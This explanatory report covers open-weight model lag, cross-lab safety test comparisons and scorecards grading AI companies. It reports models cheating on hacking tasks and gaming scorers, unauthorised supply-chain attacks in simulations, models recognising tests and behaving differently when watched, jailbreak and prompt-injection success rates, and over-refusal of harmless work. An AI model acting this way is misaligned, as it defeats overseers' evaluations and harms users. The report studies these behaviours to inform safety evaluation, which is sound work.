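Part of the spread comes from measurement error. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, had passed that level five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, and at the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, an error of 3 points changes the estimated lag by about two and a half months. Epoch's estimate of four months in May, up from an earlier three, is therefore weak evidence that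 open-weight models were falling further behind.

The gap between developers also depends on which skill is tested. A developer can catch up in general ability while remaining further behind in hacking, or the reverse. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models.

The December figures describe individual models instead of an average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated them from Artificial Analysis scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model and Ergo the best American one, so a customer that won't use Chinese models faces nearly twice the lag. Counting back 177 days from 3 December gives 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. Raschka therefore seems to measure up to the day of the comparison, so the lag would grow daily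 until a better open-weight model appears.

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. Private benchmarks may also test different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

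The October update to the Artificial Analysis index similarly widened the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet published that model's weights, and the best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. In September, Mozilla had used an earlier version of the index to argue that open models had caught up on capability and price. That conclusion depended heavily on which tests the index included and whether promised weights counted as open.

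Forecasts of when the gap will close are even less reliable. In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, so if both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. An earlier forecast, Dborin's *Prediction*, extended similar trend lines in June 2026 and found that they would meet on 3 December, but by Raschka's count the best open-weight model was still three months behind on that date.

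## What happens when rival models take the same safety tests

Testers compare the safety of rival models by giving them the same harmful requests, or putting them in the same simulated situations, and counting how often each one helps a criminal or breaks its user's rules. A high capability score doesn't show how a model will behave in these tests. Few such safety comparisons exist, and most of the detailed ones compare American models with Chinese ones.

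### What a fair comparison holds constant

Each model should get the same prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts, and the same grader should mark the replies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to do this in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent each model 30 malicious requests about hacking, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, an attack meant to get round a model's safeguards. Other language models graded the replies.

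The result can depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a safeguard fails 5% of the time, someone who makes 30 independent attempts has a 79% chance of getting through at least once. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on every model and reported the most effective one for each. That is fairer than using a single jailbreak on all of them, which might happen to work unusually well on one model. But 30 requests is a small sample, so a model that refuses all of them could still comply with almost 10% of similar requests.

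Test settings are harder to equalise, because only some models come with filters as well as trained refusals. CAISI left on the filters that American companies apply to their public models. It ran the Chinese models on its own computers with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. The comparison shows what an attacker would face, but not which company better trains its models to refuse. Z.ai's hosted service might also give different results. People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its trained refusals too, so CAISI treats its figures for these models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

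Tests of hacking ability need to run without filters, because a refusal would hide what the model could do. CAISI switched off the American models' filters for these tests, so the scores don't measure the safeguards on the versions available to the public.

### Two ways to fail

A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. A test that counts only the first error gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

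Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A cautious model answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, while a permissive model answers 10% and refuses 1%. Over a million requests, the cautious model gives 50 harmful answers instead of 100, but refuses about 90,000 more harmless requests. That might be a good trade for questions about growing dangerous viruses and a bad one for questions about household chemicals.

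Hugging Face ran into the second error after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. American frontier models declined to help it investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tracing an attack can look a lot like carrying one out. CAISI's set of malicious requests can't detect this kind of failure, because every request in it should be refused.

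Two shared benchmarks treat refusals of harmless requests differently. HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers launched in 2024, combines five existing tests. One includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, so a model that refuses too much loses points. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and counts a refusal as a safe answer.

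AILuminate grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent" by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference group of small open-weight models. In the first results, from December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "Very Good", GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got "Good", and no model got "Excellent". The grades are coarse enough that a developer could cut unsafe answers by more than half without earning a better one, because "Good" covers rates from 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate. Both benchmarks also consist mainly of short exchanges, while many of the newer concerns involve models that act on their own for hours.

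### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used tests it had built for its own models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models for the exercise, so the results reflect the models more than the products customers used.

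Anthropic's tests were mostly long simulated conversations about difficult situations, including requests for help with misuse and opportunities for sabotage. No model appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Such differences among OpenAI's models make it hard to give the company a single safety score.

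OpenAI's tests showed a trade-off between refusing to answer and answering incorrectly. On factual questions without a search tool, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Neither pattern is obviously safer, since a doctor might prefer no answer to a wrong one, while a student might find a model that refuses most questions useless.

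The exercise was useful partly because each company had different ideas about what to test. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for one research team to cover. However, the companies don't appear to have published a second round, and they have since replaced all six models with much more capable ones.

### American tests of Chinese models

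Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, soon after it became popular, and got past its safeguards every time. The safeguards on OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26% of the time.

CAISI ran a larger comparison that September, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. For a set of requests that included phishing and malware, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US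 Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

CAISI's next two evaluations can't extend this comparison. In late 2025, CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking's capability and political censorship but not its resistance to misuse. In spring 2026, it evaluated only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The July test of GLM-5.2 gave more mixed results. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose, over as many as 300 steps. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. A single safety score would have hidden the difference between recognising malicious wording and refusing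 to help build attacks.

Later that month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or break into simulated networks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, but with their filters off. Kimi K3 was less capable of doing damage than those models, but a user who downloaded it would have faced fewer obstacles.

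Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI assessed it on 17 September. That assessment was still the newest model assessment in NIST's news list in early December. Anthropic later tested the same model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

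The table gives the share of harmful requests or attacks that got through in the three comparisons with published rates.

| Tester and date | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania, early 2025 | DeepSeek R1: 100% | o1-preview: 26% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | Reference models: 8% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | GLM-5.3: 64–100% | Claude models: 0% |

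Every row uses different requests and attacks, so the rates can't establish a trend. Claude's zero means only that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed on Claude. A determined attacker would look for different ones.

### Measuring effort instead of failure

AISI tests safeguards by having experts attack them until they break. It found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. If every system eventually fails, it is more useful to compare models by how much work it takes to break their safeguards.

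An expert needed 10 minutes to get harmful biological information from one leading system and more than 7 hours to get it from another released six months later, about 40 times as long. The expert could reuse a known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second. AISI expects a novice would need much longer.

Even seven hours of protection helps when a model is hosted, because the developer has time to notice the attacker's suspicious requests and can repair the weakness afterwards. The same attack would keep working on an open-weight model.

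The progress was also uneven. AISI found that safeguards against biological misuse were much stronger than those against most other kinds of misuse, and that some very recent systems still failed against basic attacks. Greater capability helped little, accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack in data from a public competition (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. If so, a faster release schedule need not weaken them, provided the company keeps paying for that work and can carry it over to each new model.

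### Whether newer versions are safer

AISI doesn't name the two systems behind the 40-fold improvement, and they may come from different companies, so the improvement may not show that newer models are safer. To check that, a tester would have to run the same test on several versions of one developer's model.

AISI came close to this in 2026, when it checked how often models broke the rules of simulated hacking tasks. Each task had an approved route to a hidden piece of text, and the institute counted runs in which a model tried a shortcut or a prohibited action instead. The Decoder gives these rates:

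| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the difference between any two OpenAI versions is small enough to be chance. Anthropic's two models don't clearly differ either, so the data show no clear improvement or decline within either company. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance, although the runs may include repeats of the same tasks.

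In a later test in September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks target software that other people rely on. The finding covers only one kind of behaviour in one set of simulations, and a model may attempt more of these attacks partly because it is better at carrying them out.

The evidence on Z.ai's models is harder to interpret. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and two months later Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. The safeguards may have gotten worse, or the results may differ because the two testers used different requests and attacks.

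The models' abilities changed more clearly. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Even if the refusal rate had stayed the same, each failure to refuse would have become more dangerous, so a new version can pass the same safety test as the old one and still pose a greater risk.

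### Whether faster companies score worse

No published safety test covers enough companies to show whether release pace is related to safety scores. AISI's cheating test covers five models, but they come from only two developers. OpenAI's models cheated more often than Anthropic's, but with two companies, any difference in release pace will correlate with the difference in scores, either positively or negatively.

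CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 covered more developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. With five companies, a correlation between release pace and safety would have to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a correlation that strong couldn't isolate the effect of speed, because the three Chinese companies publish their weights, while the models CAISI tested from the two American companies were hosted and had filters. Chinese developers may also have smaller budgets for safety work.

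One pair of companies is evidence against a simple link between release pace and safety test results. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2, close to OpenAI's average of 56 days between numbered versions, yet GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than GPT-5.5 did. Release pace can't explain that difference, though a slower schedule might still have improved each company's results.

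A better study would run the same private test on every major version from perhaps a dozen developers and record how long each developer had worked on safeguards before each launch. Comparing a company's hurried releases with its own slower ones would then control for many of the lasting differences between companies, such as their budgets and whether they publish weights.

### When a model recognises the test

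Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a comparison even when every model gets the same prompts. If one model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will score 5%. A rival that misbehaves 7% of the time and never recognises a test will score 7% and look worse.

Models were already fairly good at spotting tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted or change its behaviour as a result.

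AISI checked more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests for signs that models acted differently when they noticed they were being tested. An automated monitor found a few such cases, but none in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose. This is mildly reassuring about models up to 2025, but the monitor read only what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that underperformed without mentioning it.

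Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that detects that a computer network is simulated may treat breaking into it as harmless. Testers can reduce both errors by making simulations more realistic, but a comparison between models is fair only if the scenario fools them all equally well. This year's version of a model may recognise a scenario that fooled last year's, and could therefore appear safer without being safer.

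### Familiar tests and unreliable graders

A developer can train a model to resist the attacks in a public safety test without making it resist others. GLM-5.2's results fit this pattern. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent. But when CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, the system succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models. Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 against the public attacks, or those attacks might have been too old to work on a recent model.

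Capability tests show the same problem more directly. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks the company chose, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind using a set that included private tests. Safety testers can also keep their prompts private, as CAISI does and as MLCommons does for AILuminate's official test, but then outsiders can't check whether the prompts are sensible.

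Grading is another source of error, because language models grade most large safety tests. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful replies but also wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Two models with true failure rates of 1% and 2% will score 3.9% and 4.7%. The second model fails twice as often as the first, but its measured failure rate is only about a fifth higher. The same grader would still clearly separate a model that fails 8% of the time from one that fails 94% of the time, so this problem affects CAISI's DeepSeek result much less than a close comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

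Models used as graders may also give higher scores to replies that resemble their own. HELM Safety uses judges from two different developers to reduce this risk. CAISI measures how much relevant detail a reply contains as well as whether the model complied. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so some attacks that appeared to succeed may have produced replies that were nearly useless to the attacker.

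In hacking tests, an automatic scorer that checks only whether a model found the hidden text will reward a model that cheated to get it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 cheating in this way. Human reviewers can catch such cases by reading the full record, but testers often lack the time.

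### Testers with something to gain

CAISI is hardly a neutral observer of competition between the United States and China. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The government has since renamed the centre CAISSI. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

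This interest probably affects what CAISI tests more than the numbers it reports. For example, CAISI measured whether Chinese models repeat their government's positions, and its published comparisons use American models mainly for reference. But it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it has published findings favourable to Chinese companies. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was more robust than other Chinese models.

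Anthropic has a more direct interest, since customers who distrust GLM-5.3 may choose Claude instead. Other testers have confirmed part of its account. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's institute also found a large increase in ability. Those results support the claim that the model is good at hacking, but they don't confirm how often its safeguards fail. To confirm that, an independent tester would need to repeat Anthropic's attacks on both GLM-5.3 and Claude, then try equally hard to find new ones for each.

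AISI has less reason to favour any of these companies, but it depends on their cooperation for much of its access. Its trends report describes the strongest and weakest safeguards without naming the models, and says it is not meant to compare developers. Anonymity may make companies more willing to let the institute attack their systems, but it also prevents customers from learning from the report which leading model took 10 minutes to break and which took 7 hours.

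## How companies' release practices are graded

AISI keeps its comparisons anonymous, but other organisations publish grades that name the companies. A customer or lawmaker can look up a grade instead of reading thousands of pages of system cards. However, the graders work mostly from documents the companies wrote about themselves.

### Turning documents into a grade

Four recent scorecards cover different parts of the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much developers disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores companies' written promises. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores how well developers document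 changes to models already in use.

| Scorecard | Companies | Questions | Who scores | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 | 37 | Seven outside reviewers | Anthropic 2.66, Mistral 0.33 (maximum 4.3) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | 100 | University researchers | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 (maximum 100) |
| SaferAI's framework scores, December 2025 | 12 | 65 | SaferAI staff | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
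| Silent Updates Scorecard, August 2026 | 9 | 29 | One researcher, checked by another | OpenAI 23, Meta 8 (maximum 37) |

Scorecard makers first choose indicators, the specific questions they will ask about every company. SaferAI took its indicators from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. That partly explains why the highest score it gave any company is only 34%.

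To grade the companies, the Future of Life Institute collected system cards, research papers, news reports and test results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. SaferAI read only the companies' safety frameworks, so that publishing more wouldn't give a company an advantage.

Scoring can be mechanical or rely on judgement. Abraham and Bucknall's questions mostly have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a developer publishes a list of changes. SaferAI scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers read all the evidence in a domain, such as risk assessment or governance, and give each company a letter grade for that domain.

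In the last step, SaferAI gives equal weight to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average 34%, and OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%, which average 33%. Without governance, which covers a company's internal chain of command, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%, so Anthropic's first place depends on how much weight governance gets.

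The weights in the Future of Life Institute's index are less explicit. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the institute averages the six domain grades. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an existential safety indicator counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

### What the graders found

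In the July index, Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) scored well above Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. The institute's report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

Some of the reviewers' criticisms concern what companies do before a launch. For the flagship models the institute examined, no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures whether people with access to a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Almost no company had obtained a fully independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted with internal use. It said that staff had been using the model widely for some time before the testing finished.

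SaferAI found that companies were better at describing how they decide to launch than at letting outsiders check the decision. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or deploy a model. All twelve scored zero on whether the company commits not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. After these ratings, in October 2026, Anthropic promised not to veto METR's reports.

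Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a framework combining the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. At least one company has already written each of these provisions, so the others can't easily argue that they are impossible. But some may suit one company's structure better than another's, and a company could copy the wording without changing its practices.

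### The fall in transparency scores

The transparency index covers a model's whole life cycle, from its training data to its effects on the economy. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats its finding that transparency declined.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers updated the questions and made several of them harder. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last. Every company sent in a report about its practices in 2024, but some didn't in 2025, so the researchers looked for the information themselves.

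However, the companies scored in both years faced the same new questions, and their scores fell by very different amounts: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral had stopped submitting a report, which may explain some of its loss, but Anthropic had also stopped, and Meta still submitted one. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers therefore seem to have become less open, though scores would probably have fallen by less than 18 points if the questions had stayed the same. The researchers could separate the decline in openness from the effect of the new questions by scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions.

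Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after launch. Companies published test results more readily, but often left out details that others would need to repeat the tests. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than its rivals do. But the top three companies, IBM, Writer, and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for information that users of a free chatbot never request.

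### Changes that nobody announces

A developer can change a hosted model at any time without renaming it. It can retrain the model, adjust a safety filter, send some requests to a cheaper model, or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects users and the developer doesn't disclose it. Launch counts don't include these updates, so they may understate how often models change.

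Customers can miss even documented changes to a model when its name stays the same. For nineteen months, customers could send requests to "deepseek-chat" while DeepSeek put ten successive releases behind that name. DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes, but a business that didn't read them could have found its software behaving differently without knowing why.

All nine developers in the scorecard use version numbers or dates, and five document a way for customers to stay on a version that won't change. Eight publish a list of changes. Only two point out which changes affect safety, such as a new filter or a difference in what the model refuses.

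A system card helps someone decide whether to trust a model only if it describes the model they are using. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to verify this. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI doesn't say which dated version it tested. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version of Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested, but customers can't check that this is the version they are using. Some of the dangerous-capability figures in Anthropic's card are also the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

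Better verification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from its files. If the files change, the code changes too. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the code can later check whether Replicate is still serving the same version.

The scorecard measures whether outsiders could spot a silent update, not how often silent updates happen. It includes a warning that a low score isn't evidence of deception. One researcher assigned all the scores. A second checked that the evidence supported them but didn't score the companies independently, so it is unclear how closely two scorers would agree.

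Customers could look for changes by testing a model repeatedly, but six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere bans it outright, yet has the highest percentage on the scorecard, 62.9% compared with OpenAI's 62.2%, because two questions about chatbots don't apply to it. Cohere also came last in SaferAI's ranking of safety frameworks, so a company can evidently be good at telling customers about version changes while promising little about catastrophic risk.

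Some laws already require new paperwork when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but they rarely define the word in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for new obligations. A large change in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require a log entry within a fixed time. The logging rule needn't delay an urgent safety fix, since the developer could make the change first and report it afterwards. The evaluation rule could slow a company that now improves its models in small, frequent steps, depending on where regulators set the threshold.

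### Comparing two rankings

Seven companies appear in both the July index and the Silent Updates Scorecard. If both reflect how careful a company is in general, they should rank these seven similarly. The table shows each company's two ranks and the square of the difference between them. The three companies tied on 15 points are each ranked fifth, the average of fourth, fifth and sixth.

| Company | Safety index | Rank | Silent updates | Rank | Squared difference |
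|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences add up to 16, so for seven companies the correlation is

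1 − (6 × 16)/(7 × (7² − 1)) = 1 − 96/336 ≈ 0.71

Adjusting for the tie gives a correlation of 0.70. The two rankings are fairly similar, but with only seven companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Meta accounts for more than half of the total difference. Without it the correlation would be 0.88, although seeing the results and then removing the company that fits worst will always make the agreement look better. Meta scored low for silent updates because the researchers gave credit only for what they could verify publicly, and they couldn't check some facts because people had to join a waiting list to use its hosted Llama models for part of the study.

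Meta lost its points on how it runs and documents its service, not on how it reports safety tests. On the seven questions about safety evaluations, it scored 4, the same as OpenAI and Google, while Mistral and DeepSeek scored zero. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers put more weight on other things, and credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find serious faults.

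Meta's position varies in the other scorecards too. SaferAI scores it one percentage point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes more explicitly how a model could lead to a catastrophe. In the transparency index, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025 among the six companies assessed in all three editions. An overall grade for Meta would depend mainly on which of these questions the grader cared about.

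### Good paperwork and safe products

A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little gets a low grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. SaferAI replies that companies ought to publicly make the promises it scores. That supports using the grades to judge whether outsiders have reason to trust a launch. The grades are less helpful for estimating how much harm the launch will do, because unpublished tests can prevent harm too.

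The opposite error is to give credit for promises that a company doesn't keep. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its safety framework to sharing test results. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) had already described a persistent gap between what companies promised in their frameworks and what they did. The institute tries to correct for this by including a domain that covers safety benchmark results and reported harms, in which xAI received an F. But reviewers warned that good benchmark results could coexist with serious harm, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions businesses that the scores don't certify how safely a model will perform.

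Written commitments are becoming more important because California can now fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vague ones, such as "We may consider delaying a launch," that are almost impossible to violate. SaferAI discourages this by marking down such language, but a low score harms a company much less than a lawsuit.

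Researchers could test the scorecards by checking whether companies with high grades later cause less harm. They would need to adjust for how people use each model and for the number of users, since a popular product will appear in more incident reports even if it is safer per conversation. Until someone does this, a high grade is better evidence that a company has described its precautions than that the precautions work.

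### Do the reviewers share a bias?

The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the institute's reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share that concern. The choice of indicators also reflects it, since one of the 37 is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Under another, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey.

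A worried panel will probably give lower grades across the board, so the lack of any score above a C+ reflects the panel's standards as much as the companies. The order of the companies is more robust. Averaging the published letter grades for the five domains other than existential safety leaves the top four and bottom three companies in the same places. Only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are almost tied, is unclear.

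SaferAI also ranks Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, which offers some support for the Future of Life Institute's ranking. But the two scorecards aren't fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence. SaferAI has its own conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked that framework third. It discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether G42 got special treatment. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

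### Mistral's complaint

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, came last in the July index. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, because the businesses that download them decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports a similar response from the company.

The complaint is partly right. One indicator covers whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights. The institute's indicators also omit an advantage of open weights, which is that a downloaded copy can't change without the user knowing. A hospital that has tested its copy of an open-weight model can be sure that the model will be the same next month, while a customer of a hosted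 service usually can't.

Most of the indicators apply equally to open and closed developers. Mistral could publish a safety framework without giving up control of anything, and it promised to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. SaferAI lists it among six companies that had not kept that promise. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish weights, and all scored higher than Mistral. Publishing weights doesn't seem to guarantee openness about other things. Developers of open models score above average as a group in the transparency index, but IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

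Mistral's argument also assumes that businesses know enough about a model to choose suitable controls. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three quarters had some safety information, but it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested the model. Only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy. A business can run its own tests, but for many of these models it has almost no safety information to start from.

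### Whether anyone grades speed

None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators measures how often a company releases models or how long it tests them. The closest one covers whether outside experts get meaningful access before launch. A reviewer could mark a company down for giving them three days, but the method doesn't require it. The institute could ask in its next survey how many working days outside evaluators had with each model before launch. The transparency index grades companies on disclosure, so a company that described a one-week test could do as well as one that described a six-month test.

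SaferAI grades whether a company commits to testing at regular intervals. Anthropic scored 100% because its framework set limits on both the time and the increase in computing power between evaluations. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. These rules govern how often a company tests, so it could follow them and still rush each test.

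Only the Silent Updates Scorecard grades developers on lengths of time, namely how much notice they give customers before retiring a model and how long their models last on average. A developer that replaces its models every few months could lose points, even if it tested each one carefully.

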